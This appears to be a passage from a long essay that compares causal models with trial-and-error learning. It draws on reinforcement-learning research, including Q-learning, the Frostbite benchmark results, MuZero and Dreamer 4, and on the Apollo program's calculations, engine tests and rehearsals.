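Elton (2020), in *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience*, tried to make "hard to vary" measurable by separating two kinds of variability. Internal variability is how far someone can alter a model without changing its predictions. Neural networks have a lot of it, because training the same network from different random starting weights can produce equally accurate versions that work differently inside. External variability is how much a model must change to fit new data. In principle, it could be measured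 as the length of the shortest program that turns the old model into one that fits the new data, though no general method can compute that length. Elton also noted that "hard to vary" has no meaning until someone specifies which alternatives are permitted, because with enough changes any explanation can become any other.

A later proposal, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), has a formula that scores an explanation E by its accuracy minus a penalty for complexity:

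hv(E) = log(Acc(E)) − k(E)

An explanation is hard to vary if every small edit to it lowers the score. This definition is precise, but it makes being hard to vary similar to ordinary simplicity, and Deutsch says the two differ. "Demeter did it", for example, is very simple but also very easy to vary.

Elton concluded that deep learning would never be capable of some kinds of extrapolation. In his earlier work, a system trained on explosives and propellants had predicted that a sugar molecule would be highly explosive. Such failures are evidence about the systems of that time, but his essay contains no proof that a trained network cannot learn a hard-to-vary theory.

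Deutsch's account also weakens the contrast between causal models and trial and error. Like the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that scientists guess at theories rather than derive them from data, then use criticism and experiment to throw out the bad guesses. Elton classes this process with evolutionary algorithms, which vary programs and keep the better ones. Craik likewise valued mental models because they allow a "trial of alternatives" that costs less than building each bridge. On both accounts people still make many trials, but most of the failures happen in thought, before anyone builds a rocket.

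### Finding out how far a model reaches

The main difficulty for Deutsch is that nobody can see in advance where a model will stop working. He partly concedes this, writing that reach plays no role in creating or justifying an explanation and that people discover it only afterwards, "sometimes long after". *A Critique of Popper's Views on Scientific Method* (Maxwell, 1972) argues similarly that Popper gave no reason to expect his rules to serve the aims of science better than any others. One can also ask of Deutsch's rule why explanations that people find hard to alter should fit nature better than others.

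The history of Newton's law shows that the worry is practical. In the 1840s the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier trusted the law when Uranus strayed from its calculated path, and inferred that an unknown planet was pulling on it. In 1846 observers found Neptune close to where he had said it would be. Mercury's orbit was also slightly off, and in 1859 Le Verrier proposed another unseen body, near the Sun. Astronomers looked for it for decades, but it did not exist. The law was slightly wrong there, and Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the difference in 1915. Le Verrier used the same hard-to-vary model and the same method both times, and he could not have determined from the model alone whether the cause was an unseen body or an error in the law.

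Deutsch can answer that he never promised certainty. He holds that even the best explanations contain mistakes, but that it is still reasonable to rely on the only good one available. When a hard-to-vary theory fails, the failure is useful because defenders cannot quietly adjust the theory to hide it. Mercury's orbit remained a known problem for more than fifty years because it was so hard to explain away under Newton's law.

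For premise 2, this means that the engineers needed both a causal model and grounds for believing that it held where they meant to use it. The Moon's orbit gave them those grounds for gravity. They had no comparable evidence about how a new engine would burn or how firm the lunar soil would be, so they had to build things and try them.

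## What trial-and-error learning can reach

Premise 3 is that a system that only tries things and keeps what works needs trials that densely cover the situations it will meet. Whether that is true depends on how much the system can learn from each trial.

### One update, with numbers

Q-learning, one of the simplest kinds of reinforcement learning, keeps an estimate for every action in every situation. The estimate Q(s, a) is the total reward the program can expect if it takes action a in situation s and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each action, the program corrects the estimate:

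new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and "max" takes the highest estimate for any action a′ available there. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, and α sets the size of the correction.

Suppose a video game character is standing on a river bank and can wait or jump onto an ice floe. The program controlling it estimates 21 points for waiting and 20 for jumping. It usually takes the action with the higher estimate but sometimes acts at random, and this time it jumps. It earns 10 points, and its highest estimate for any action from the floe is 30. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the jump now looks worth 10 + 0.9 × 30 = 37 points, which is 17 more than the old estimate. The new estimate is 20 + 0.1 × 17 = 21.7, which is higher than the estimate for waiting, so the program will now usually jump. It has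 not predicted where the floe will drift, which is why researchers call this method model-free.

Learning is much slower when rewards come late. Suppose all estimates start at zero and the only reward, 100 points, follows the last of three actions. The first success raises the estimate for the last action to 10 and leaves the others at zero. The second success raises the estimate for the middle action to 0.9. The estimate for the first action stays at zero until the third success, which raises it to 0.08. The program learns nothing before the first success, which has to happen by chance.

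Natural selection follows the same cycle without a learner. Mutation supplies the variants, each life is a trial, and inheritance keeps what worked. If one animal in 1,000 carries a gene that gives it 1% more surviving offspring than the rest, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 1% per generation. Carriers then make up half the population after about 700 generations, unless the gene dies out by chance early on. The population improves because the less successful variants leave fewer descendants.

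### The Frostbite comparison

Ten years ago, machines needed so many trials that premise 3 looked very plausible. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) compared people with the Deep Q-Network (DQN), which used a neural network to calculate the estimates in Q-learning from the images on a screen. DQN had learned 49 Atari games and matched or beat people on 29 of them. It did badly at Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes and must then get inside before time runs out.

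A professional gamer practised Frostbite for about two hours. DQN trained on 200 million frames, or about 924 hours of play, and still reached less than 10% of the gamer's score. Later versions reached 83% and 96%, but one of them was below 3.5% after its first two hours, compared with about 1.5% for random play. Two of the researchers watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube, and both matched the gamer's average within 20 minutes of practice.

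One reviewer objected that people bring years of experience to a new game, while DQN starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point, since people "never start completely from scratch". They added that people can switch at once to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score or narrowly beating a friend, whereas DQN would need retraining. The comparison is therefore good evidence that prior knowledge reduces the number of trials needed, but it cannot show how few a machine with similar knowledge would need.

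Machines now learn far more from two hours of play. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, the first system to beat people's mean and median scores across a set of 26 Atari games after two hours of practice. It still did poorly on Frostbite, scoring 296, against 4,335 for the human player and 65 for random play. In November 2026, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox reported in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* that the BBF system averaged 2,419 on Frostbite, which is 55% of the way from random play to the human score. Their own system, which combines five copies of BBF, did better than BBF across the 26 games but worse on Frostbite, scoring 1,955.

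Prior knowledge can save much more trial and error. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write programs to play simple games and revise them based on how they played. In DoorKey, where the player must find a key and open a door, the programs reached an 80% success rate after an average of 1,789 steps of play, including failed attempts. DreamerV3, a strong reinforcement-learning system, took 400,000 steps to reach that rate, and DQN did not reach it in 10 million. GPT-6 Astra could read the game's source code, but in separate runs without the code its programs also ended with perfect scores. The game is public, so descriptions of it were probably in the model's training data, which makes the result weak evidence about unfamiliar tasks.

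### Searching for a launch

Even a learner with little prior knowledge may not need dense coverage. Suppose a rocket launch has six settings with 100 possible values each, and only one of the 10¹² combinations reaches the target. A learner told only whether each launch hit or missed would have to try half the combinations on average, which would take about 1.4 billion years at one launch a day.

The search is much shorter if the learner also finds out how far each launch fell short or overshot. In the simplified flight to the Moon's distance, Newton's laws gave a speed of 10.93 km/s. A learner that doesn't know those laws, but assumes that a faster spacecraft goes farther, can start with the middle speed in the range from 7.8 to 11.0 km/s and halve the range after each launch. Launches at 9.4, 10.2, 10.6, 10.8 and 10.9 km/s all fall short, the last at 293,000 km. A sixth, at 10.95 km/s, overshoots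 to 502,000 km. Twelve launches narrow the speed down to a range of less than 1 m/s.

Halving the range seven times is enough to choose among 100 values, so six settings would take 42 launches if each could be corrected separately. In a real flight the settings affect one another, so the learner would have to go through them several times, but even ten rounds would still take only 420 launches.

Chollet's network needs examples from across the whole range if it must learn the right settings for any target. Hitting one target is easier because it requires only a series of corrections that bring the network closer. Premise 3 is therefore too strong as a general rule about trial and error, though it remains plausible for a system that must be right the first time in any situation.

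Halving works only if a small change in a setting causes a small change in the outcome. It doesn't work on a combination lock, because a guess with one wrong digit fails as completely as a guess with four. Rockets have both kinds of problem, since a rocket's path changes gradually with its speed, but a fuel tank either holds or bursts.

The learner also needs informative feedback. When a rocket explodes on the pad, engineers learn nothing about whether its course was right. Frostbite gives points for each new floe. Lake and colleagues pointed out that without those points, DQN would have had to build a whole igloo by accident before it earned anything. Zhang and colleagues tested this by removing the intermediate rewards from several games. In one StarCraft battle, a conventional reinforcement-learning system's win rate fell from 95% to zero. The win rate of programs written by GPT-6 Astra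 fell from 85% to 56% in the same battle, and they still won every time in the other three battles.

Whether trial and error is practical also depends on the consequences of failure. Even forty-two launches, very few compared with 10¹², are far too many if each one carries a crew. Engineers could fire an engine repeatedly on a test stand because a failure there meant losing hardware and time, but no astronauts died. Trials in the physical world can also be too dangerous for a partly trained robot, which is one reason to let it practise in simulation.

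### Practising inside a learned model

In model-based reinforcement learning, a system learns to predict the results of its actions, then tries out actions on the predictor. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the idea to two designs from 1990, by Richard Sutton and Jürgen Schmidhuber, and finds that the approach helps most when real trials are scarce or expensive.

MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced, has three parts:

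- One part turns the current board or screen into a list of numbers, the hidden state.
- Another takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state.
- The last estimates, for any hidden state, which moves look promising and how well the game will end.

MuZero can apply the second part repeatedly to follow a line of play many moves ahead without making a move. It simulated 800 continuations for each move in a board game. Nobody gave it the rules for how the board changes. It was trained only to predict rewards, good moves and outcomes accurately, so its hidden state did not have to resemble a board. In Go, chess and shogi, it still matched the superhuman play of AlphaZero, which used the same kind of search but had the rules.

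MuZero therefore learned by trial and error a model that predicts the results of actions. But learning the model takes trials too. According to *EfficientZero V2* (2024), MuZero scored 255 on Frostbite after two hours of play and DreamerV3 scored 909, while BBF, which doesn't plan with a model, scored 2,385. A model trained on so little play can be too inaccurate to be worth using.

A system can also learn its model from recordings of others. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4 on about 2,500 hours of people playing Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools. Dreamer 4 learned to predict the video that would follow each mouse movement and key press, then practised only inside its own predictions. It took no actions in the real game until it was tested, when it made an iron pickaxe in 29% of hour-long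 episodes and found diamonds in 0.7%. Experienced people need about 20 minutes to find a diamond.

Hafner and colleagues also tested how well the predictor could apply what it learned about actions in one world to others. They trained a version on video from all of Minecraft's worlds but gave it the players' key presses only for the Overworld, where the game starts. Its predictions of what actions would do in the two other worlds, which look very different, scored 76% to 80% on a scale where a version trained without key presses scored zero and one trained with all of them scored 100%. The two worlds were not wholly new to the predictor, because it had seen video of them. But it predicted the effects of actions this well without any examples of what key presses did there, which is evidence against a strict reading of premise 3.

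Later systems have improved on these results. In *Embodied Graph* (2026), a model built around relations between objects was the only method tested that found diamonds within 5 million training steps. In *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026), the Mirror system made an iron pickaxe in 8.6% of episodes after about 10 million steps, compared with 1.7% for DreamerV3. General-purpose models do far better. In *EviCraft* (2026), DeepSeek v4.1 Flash reached diamonds in 32% of runs under the harder of two sets of conditions. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) reports that a team of Gemini 4 agents has won the whole game. These tests differ in rules and controls, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

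A system that practices inside a learned model can learn to exploit the model's mistakes. In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, Kieto (2026) trained a player for a ten-hero battle game entirely inside such a model. At first the player won no real games. Longer practice games and different rewards raised its success rate to 34%, but with further training the rate collapsed, while its results inside the model showed no sign of the decline. The model was accurate about the games it had learned from, but in the player's own games it predicted 1.79 times as many fallen towers as there really were.

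Kieto then kept retraining the model on the player's latest real games, and held the player close to its best version so far. The player won 70% of its real games from one side of the map. It won none from the other side, where the opponent's program also loses when it plays itself. In a controlled comparison, the better model alone accounted for 9 percentage points of the improvement. Heroes still died less than half as often in the model as they should have, which seems to be why the player took reckless risks in real games, losing 3.3 heroes for each one it killed. The whole process used about 46,000 real games, so practice in the model did not remove the need for real trials.

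### Where the errors happen

Some philosophers would say that MuZero's simulated moves are still trial and error. Karl Popper held that knowledge grows in the same way from the amoeba to Einstein, by making attempts and eliminating mistakes. An amoeba dies with its bad solution, but a scientist can discard a bad theory and survive because the theory is separate from her. Popper (1968) argued that problems, theories and arguments are more than the mental states of those who think about them.

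In 1960, the psychologist Donald Campbell made the comparison with evolution more exact by describing all gains in knowledge as blind variation and selective retention, a process that produces variants, selects among them and preserves the successful ones. "Blind" means that the variants appear without advance knowledge of which will succeed, though they need not be random. Campbell applied the idea even to perception. A bat detects a cave wall from the echoes of its calls instead of by flying into it. In his view, perception and thought do save trials, but they are themselves products of earlier blind variation.

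In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett ranked creatures by how they test their ideas. Darwinian creatures have a fixed design and survive only if it suits their environment. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try different actions and repeat those that bring rewards, as DQN does. Popperian creatures first test actions on an inner model, as MuZero does. Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also use thinking tools made by others, such as words and equations. The Apollo engineers belong in this last group, and a language model that reads a game's source code has at least something in common with them.

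On this view, a model lets a learner make errors with few consequences. Like Deutsch's account, this weakens the contrast between causal models and trial and error. The view explains less about where good ideas come from. In *The magic of Popper vs. the magic of Darwin*, Brette objects that Popper's account concentrates on selection, although scientists could test endless propositions. A learner that produced propositions blindly would face the same problem as the learner with 10¹² launches.

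Pearl makes a similar objection to machine learning. He imagines its most ambitious form as a simulated amoeba that mutates and reproduces until it becomes an Einstein. He allows that evolution may have worked this way but considers it a bad research strategy. Most mutations are useless or harmful, and selection takes too long to sort them. When COVID-19 broke out, for example, the data were sparse and unreliable, and people had to act quickly on existing models of how epidemics spread. More importantly, Pearl argues that choosing an experiment already requires a theory of what each option might show.

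The launch search supports him. After the launch at 9.4 km/s fell short, the learner tried 10.2 because it assumed that more speed means more distance. That assumption is a very small causal model. Without it, the failure at 9.4 would have ruled out only that speed.

But the learner could have discovered that relation from a few earlier launches. Pearl wants learning to draw on models made by people as well as on data. MuZero shows that a system can sometimes learn a useful model without being given one, but it did so by playing games millions of times, which isn't possible when trials are scarce.

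Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra recordings of a simulated robot doing kitchen tasks. Few of the recordings showed the whole job done successfully, and the model was allowed no practice. The programs it wrote from the recordings and a task description completed all four tasks in 3% of tests. When it could also read the simulator's source code, which contains the rules of the simulated world, its programs did so in 92%. People had written those rules, as Pearl would recommend, but a system trained largely on examples could use them.

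## What the Apollo engineers calculated and what they had to test

Newton's laws describe the flight between the Earth and the Moon almost completely, so the Apollo engineers could calculate most of it before launch. They had no comparable theory of what happens inside a very large rocket engine, and they learned much of that by test-firing engines, some of which blew up.

### Paths worked out in advance

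Apollo's flight plans included the Moon's gravity, which the simplified calculation of the speed needed to reach the Moon leaves out. One result was the free-return path, on which a spacecraft crosses the Moon's orbit just ahead of the Moon, and the Moon's gravity swings it around the far side and back towards the Earth. If the main engine failed on the way out, the crew would still come home. Apollo 8, 10 and 11 set out on such paths. The Soviet Zond 5 had already flown one in September 1968, carrying two tortoises around the Moon and back to Earth.

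The method of landing also came from calculation. The propellant a rocket needs follows from an equation that the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published in 1903:

m₀ / m₁ = e^(Δv / vₑ)

m₀ is the rocket's mass before a firing, m₁ its mass afterwards, Δv the change in speed and vₑ the speed of the exhaust. Apollo's lander had an exhaust speed of about 3.05 km/s. Descending from lunar orbit takes a Δv of about 2.1 km/s, and returning to orbit takes about 1.85 km/s. Each tonne that makes the round trip therefore needs about 2.65 tonnes of propellant, ignoring the tanks and engines. The capsule that brought the crew back to Earth had a mass of about 5.6 tonnes, so taking it down to the surface and up again would have used nearly 15 tonnes of propellant, about the mass of the whole lander.

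John Houbolt, a NASA engineer, argued for leaving the capsule in lunar orbit and sending down a small lander, which would later have to find the capsule and dock with it. NASA chose this plan, lunar orbit rendezvous, in July 1962. No spacecraft docked with another until Gemini 8 in March 1966.

Engines never deliver exactly the planned push, so controllers also had to find out where the spacecraft really was. They did this by combining predictions with measurements. In its simplest form, the method is:

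new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K = p² / (p² + m²)

where p is the typical error of the prediction and m that of the measurement. Suppose that the laws of motion put the spacecraft 100,000 km away, give or take 3 km, and a radio measurement gives 100,004 km, give or take 1 km. Then K is 9/10, the new estimate is 100,003.6 km, and its typical error is 0.95 km, smaller than either of the others.

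This has the same form as the update in Q-learning, which also moves an old estimate part of the way towards new evidence. But the prediction here came from Newton's laws, so a few measurements improved the estimate a lot. Apollo 11 needed only one of its four planned course corrections on the way to the Moon, which changed its speed by about 6 m/s. According to NASA's *What Made Apollo A Success?* (1970), a collection of articles by the program's managers, computers on the ground calculated the spacecraft's path for most of the flight, with the rendezvous as the main exception.

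Planners also calculated how much error they could accept, without having to learn it from a crash. The lander's guidance system could be off by one degree in pitch and still guide a landing if the landing radar worked. But an error of half a degree would make it unable to guide a safe escape back to orbit. The crew aligned the system about an hour and a half before the descent, so the planners limited the gyroscope's drift to 0.33 degrees an hour.

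### The F-1 engine

Five F-1 engines lifted the Saturn V rocket off the ground, and each burned about 2.6 tonnes of propellant a second. The design called for a pressure of 1,125 pounds per square inch in the combustion chamber. At the time, engineers had managed only 520 (McCutcheon, 2021, *U.S. Manned Rocket Propulsion Evolution*).

The injector at the top of the chamber was a metal plate about a metre across with many small holes. Streams of kerosene and liquid oxygen from the holes collided and broke into droplets, which evaporated and burned. If the pressure rose slightly on one side of the chamber, propellant there could burn faster and raise the pressure further. The result was a wave that spun around the chamber about 500 times a second. This is called combustion instability, and it could burn through the engine in milliseconds.

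*Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines* (Oefelein and Yang, 1993) gives the fullest account of the problem and collects the available test records into one database. Of 44 early injector tests in 1959 and 1960, 20 became unstable without any outside disturbance, with pressure swings larger than the average chamber pressure. In June 1962 an instability destroyed a complete engine. Ten more damaging episodes followed, according to McCutcheon, and NASA had no other suitable engine.

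From October 1962 to September 1966, NASA and the engine's maker, Rocketdyne, ran an all-out effort called Project First, which included about 2,000 of the roughly 3,200 full-scale tests in the engine's development. The engineers tried 14 basic patterns of holes and 15 arrangements of baffles, metal dividers that stick out from the injector and split the space in front of it into compartments. McCutcheon multiplies these to get 210 designs, but Oefelein and Yang list only 32 combinations. Two closely related patterns with one type of baffle accounted for about 90% of the tests, and a single combination accounted for 1,307 tests. Within that combination, the engineers kept changing details such as the size and angle of the holes to improve a promising design, which takes far fewer tests than covering every possibility.

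An unstable engine design could pass many tests by chance. If instability occurred in one firing in 100, engineers would have a 37% chance of seeing 100 good firings in a row, yet a rocket with five such engines would fail on about one flight in 20. The engineers therefore set off a small bomb, with less than a gram of powder, inside the running engine. The explosion briefly changed the pressure by about as much as the average pressure, and instruments recorded how long the oscillations took to die away. Each test then gave a time in milliseconds, whereas a test without a bomb usually showed only that nothing had gone wrong. Engineers could use this time, like the distance by which a launch falls short, to see whether a change had helped even when the design was still not good enough.

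Theory guided many of the changes. Researchers at Princeton had found that sideways waves drew their energy mainly from burning close to the injector. The F-1 engineers therefore widened the fuel holes, which slowed the fuel and made larger droplets that burned farther away. Before this change, the oscillations after a bomb had not died away. With the holes at their widest, they died away in 200 milliseconds on average, though the time varied a lot. When the engineers also angled the fuel streams to meet farther from the injector than the oxygen streams did, the average fell to 27 milliseconds in one series of tests.

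The engineers sometimes predicted results beyond their data. After tests with oxygen entering at 42 and 52 metres per second, they extended the trend and expected the engine to recover within 10 milliseconds at speeds above 61. They tried 68.5, and the engine recovered from six bombs in 14 milliseconds or less. Their prediction about stability was nearly right, but the engine became less efficient and pushing the oxygen through the holes took about twice as much pressure, so they had to look for another solution.

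The theory had large gaps. Engineers knew from earlier work that baffles weaken sideways waves, and no F-1 injector without them ever recovered from a bomb. But at first the version with baffles became unstable more often than the flat one, although less violently. The number of compartments had no consistent effect on how fast oscillations died away. Two new kinds of oscillation also appeared, and one, a low hum the engineers called "buzz", never fully went away. In the later stages, angling the oxygen streams next to the baffles away from them helped most, cutting the recovery time from about 60 milliseconds to under 13.

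The final design met its limit of 45 milliseconds. According to NASA's *Solving Combustion Instability and Saving America's First Trips to the Moon*, 65 of the engines flew on 13 Saturn V rockets without instability. In 1993, Oefelein and Yang still considered data from full-scale tests the best guide for designing such engines.

The F-1 is a serious problem for premise 2 if the premise means that a causal model replaced trial and error. The engineers used partial models to decide what was worth trying, but they had to run tests to find out whether it worked. Small-scale chambers with transparent walls helped them see what the burning propellant did, but could not exactly reproduce the full engine's conditions. Still, blind trial and error would have done much worse. If a design had six dimensions with only ten settings each, 2,000 tests would cover 0.2% of the combinations.

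### One step per flight

NASA also built up to the landing through a series of flights, each of which had something particular to find out.

| Flights | Dates | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ranger 7, 8 and 9 | 1964–65 | Photograph the Moon close up before crashing into it |
| Gemini 3 to 12 | 1965–66 | Practise rendezvous, docking, spacewalks and long flights with crews |
| Surveyor 1 to 7 | 1966–68 | Land gently without a crew and test the soil |
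| Apollo 4 | November 1967 | Fly the first Saturn V and test the heat shield at lunar-return speed |
| Apollo 5 | January 1968 | Run the lander's engines in space without a crew |
| Apollo 6 | April 1968 | Fly the Saturn V again |
| Apollo 7 | October 1968 | Fly a crew around the Earth for 11 days |
| Apollo 8 | December 1968 | Take a crew into lunar orbit without a lander |
| Apollo 9 | March 1969 | Fly the lander with a crew in Earth orbit |
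| Apollo 10 | May 1969 | Rehearse the mission in lunar orbit, without landing |

NASA's first six Rangers all failed, so even hitting the Moon with a working camera took several attempts. The failures came from faults in rockets, electronics and guidance equipment, not from Newton's law. Such faults can keep a spacecraft from following a correctly calculated path.

Some scientists had feared that a lander would sink into deep dust, and neither calculations nor photographs from above could rule this out. Five of the seven Surveyor spacecraft landed safely and showed that the ground was firm enough for a crewed landing. The Soviet Luna 9 had made the first gentle landing in February 1966, four months before Surveyor 1.

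During the Gemini flights, NASA learned that long tasks on spacewalks were more exhausting in a pressure suit than it had expected. Astronauts had practised in aircraft that flew along curved paths and made the people inside weightless for up to half a minute, which was too short to reveal the problem. After several astronauts struggled in orbit, later crews trained under water, where they could work for much longer.

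In NASA's collection, George Low, who managed the Apollo spacecraft program, explained that each flight in the sequence should add as much new experience as possible without demanding more than the crews and equipment could handle. A flight that added too little would expose astronauts to danger without bringing the landing much closer, but people had time to learn only a limited number of new procedures.

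The planners changed the sequence as results came in. Kraft, Mayer and colleagues recall in *Flexible Yet Disciplined Mission Planning* that in late 1963 the planners expected 16 development flights on the two larger Saturn rockets, with six to eight more in reserve. By mid-1968 they had cut the remaining flights with a complete spacecraft to three. When the lander fell behind schedule that August, they decided to send Apollo 8 around the Moon without one. After Apollo 9 they considered landing on the next flight, but decided that too much was still unknown, including how the lander would behave so far from Earth and whether two spacecraft could meet in lunar orbit. Apollo 10 took the lander down to about 15 km above the surface and back, leaving the final descent, landing, surface work and ascent for Apollo 11.

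### Tests and rehearsals on the ground

The teams could repeat the dangerous parts of a flight on the ground at much lower cost. They dropped the spacecraft by parachute 40 times, and the capsule onto land 48 times and into water 52 times. They ran the lander's descent engine for a total of 220 minutes.

Another kind of test looked for faults in individual parts. In *Testing to Ensure Mission Success*, Simpkinson argued that tests would be almost unnecessary in theory, but are needed because designs are imperfect, materials don't always behave as expected and workers make mistakes. After three astronauts died in a fire during a launch rehearsal in January 1967, NASA found that many finished parts were tested too gently or not at all. By December 1969, teams had carried out more than 15,000 tests under stricter rules, shaking parts and exposing them to heat and cold. About 5% of the parts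 failed the shaking tests and 10% failed the heat and cold tests, although they had otherwise been ready to install. Simpkinson estimated that the testing removed about 65 potentially critical failures per flight.

Most of these tests were not trial-and-error learning in the sense of premise 3, because the engineers already knew how the parts should work. An engineer can understand perfectly how a relay works and still not know that a particular relay has a loose ball of solder inside. But some failures exposed design mistakes, and this happened more often than the engineers had expected.

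Crews practised in simulators that reproduced the controls, the computers and the view from the windows. *Apollo Experience Report* (Woodling, Faber and colleagues, 1973) counts 29,967 hours of this training for Apollo up to the fifteenth mission. The crews of the landing missions spent slightly more than half of their training time in simulators. Two astronauts made more than 220 simulated landings to settle how strongly the lander should respond to its hand control. To practise the last 150 metres of the descent, pilots flew a training vehicle whose jet engine carried five-sixths of its weight, so that it handled as if in lunar gravity. In May 1968 Neil Armstrong ejected from an early version moments before it crashed.

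The simulators were causal models built as machines. They contained the equations of motion and models of the spacecraft's systems, and let people try actions without suffering the consequences. Another *Apollo Experience Report* (Gilbert, 1973) describes a separate set of simulators that engineers used to check the guidance systems, because NASA had time and money for only a few development flights. These simulators revealed many unexpected problems in how the crew and the software worked together.

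### The alarms on Apollo 11

The best-known benefit of this practice came minutes before the first landing, when the lander's computer showed a 1202 alarm. Few people knew what it meant. According to the Apollo 11 Lunar Surface Journal, the computer had seven small blocks of memory for the jobs it was running and five larger ones for jobs that needed more room. A 1202 alarm meant it had run out of the small blocks, and a 1201 alarm meant it had run out of the large ones.

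On 5 July, 11 days before launch, the simulation supervisor Richard Koos set off a 1201 alarm during a practice landing. Steve Bales, the controller responsible for the guidance computer, could not identify the alarm and wrongly called off the landing. Koos then put the team through four more hours of training on alarms, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Troubleshooting 101 (1201 actually, and 1202 too)*. The flight director, Gene Kranz, ordered a review of every possible computer alarm, and Bales's colleague Jack Garman handwrote a list of the right response to each, as Monash Lens' *Koos control* (2019) recounts. O'Neill (2013), in *Plan, Train, and Fly*, places the rehearsal before Apollo 10 instead, but agrees that it led to the review.

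During the real landing, Bales and Garman quickly judged that the crew could continue. They were partly recalling the list, but they also understood that the alarm was harmless because the overloaded computer was dropping less important jobs and still doing the essential ones. Controllers could check this by comparing the paths computed by the lander's two guidance systems with the path measured by tracking from the ground.

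The rehearsal had not covered the cause of the overload. The crew had left on a radar they would need if they had to return to the capsule, and it was taking up the computer's time. But the rehearsal had prepared the team for this type of failure, and that was enough. Kranz and a colleague wrote in NASA's collection that the teams had already discussed, documented and simulated about 80% of all the problems that occurred in flight.

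### What nobody foresaw

The first Saturn V flight, Apollo 4, went almost perfectly. On the second, Apollo 6, the rocket shook along its length about five times a second towards the end of the first stage's burn. Engineers call this pogo, after the pogo stick. A small change in thrust shakes the fuel and oxygen lines, which changes the flow of propellant, which changes the thrust again. The Apollo engineers later fixed it by putting pockets of helium gas in the oxygen lines to absorb the surges.

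Then two of the five engines on the second stage shut down early, and the third stage's engine failed to restart in orbit. The trouble started in a thin, flexible pipe that carried very cold hydrogen to an engine's igniter. In ground tests, frozen and liquid air had coated the cold pipe and damped its vibration. In the vacuum of space no coating formed, so the pipe shook until it broke. A second engine stopped because of crossed wires. The pipe had passed its tests in conditions that seemed close to those of flight, but nobody had considered the effect of the air. Engineers reproduced the failure once they tested the pipes in a vacuum.

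A panel also came off the section of the rocket that held the lander. Investigators considered four explanations and ruled out vibration after extensive tests. They concluded that air and moisture trapped inside a badly bonded panel had heated up and blown it apart. NASA corrected these faults through ground tests and design changes, and the next Saturn V carried the crew of Apollo 8.

The Moon's gravity was another surprise. In 1968 Paul Muller and William Sjogren, at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, studied tracking records from the Lunar Orbiters, five spacecraft that had photographed possible landing sites. The orbiters had sped up and slowed down slightly as they passed over some of the Moon's large, round plains. Muller and Sjogren inferred that unusually dense material lay underneath, and called these regions mass concentrations, or mascons. As with Uranus and Neptune, Newton's law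 was right, but astronomers did not know about all the masses to put into it. Low cited the resulting navigation difficulties as one reason to send Apollo 8 into lunar orbit.

Apollo 11 landed about 6 km beyond its target, partly because of errors in the gravity model and partly because of small, unplanned pushes on the spacecraft. For Apollo 12, the controllers still had no perfect map of the Moon's gravity, so they compared the radio signals from the lander with the signals they had predicted, calculated how far off course it was, and had the crew enter a single correction to the landing site's position. Apollo 12 landed about 160 metres from Surveyor 3, which had been on the Moon for two and a half years.

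The most serious surprise came in April 1970, when an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 about 320,000 km from Earth. The cause was a ground procedure before the flight, in which workers ran the tank's heater for hours to empty it. The heater's safety switches were made for 28 volts, but the ground equipment supplied 65, so the switches welded shut and the heat damaged the wiring inside the tank.

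Apollo 13's capsule was losing its oxygen and power, so the three astronauts moved into the lander, which was meant to support two people for about two days, though the return took almost four. They steered both spacecraft with the lander's engine, an emergency procedure that planners had already prepared and Apollo 9 had tried in Earth orbit. Apollo 13 had left its free-return path the day before to reach its landing site, and a first firing of about half a minute put it back on a path to Earth. A second firing, after it had passed behind the Moon, shortened the return by about ten hours. Nobody had flown either manoeuvre from that position, but both were calculated with the same equations as the original flight plan.

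Other parts of the rescue needed improvisation. The lander's filters could not remove enough carbon dioxide for three people, and the capsule's square filters did not fit the lander's round openings. Engineers on the ground built an adapter from things they knew were on board, including tape and flight plan covers, and read the instructions to the crew by radio. In a simulation before Apollo 10, trainers had cut the capsule's power at a similar point in the flight, and the controllers had failed to get the lander working in time. A small team had then worked out how to use the lander as a lifeboat. Apollo 13 is therefore good evidence that people can combine models, spare parts and earlier rehearsals in a new way within hours, but weaker evidence that they can do so without the rehearsals.

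### How new the first landing was

By July 1969, crews had already launched on the Saturn V, flown to the Moon, orbited it, met another spacecraft there and returned to Earth. Uncrewed spacecraft had landed gently on the surface. But people had not yet flown the last 15 km down, worked on the surface or taken off again. The only full test of those steps was to do them, as Kraft and colleagues acknowledge. Premise 1 is true of those steps and of the mission as a whole, but most of the mission's parts had close precedents, many of which NASA had created on purpose.

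If only landings count as attempts, the record fits premise 2 well, because Apollo 11 and the five later crews that tried to land all succeeded on their first try. But if every engine firing, dropped capsule and practice landing also counts, the engineers made many thousands of trials, about the lower end of what Chollet thought a neural network would need. The comparison is not exact, because his network would have to launch a whole rocket each time, while the engineers mostly tested one part at a time.

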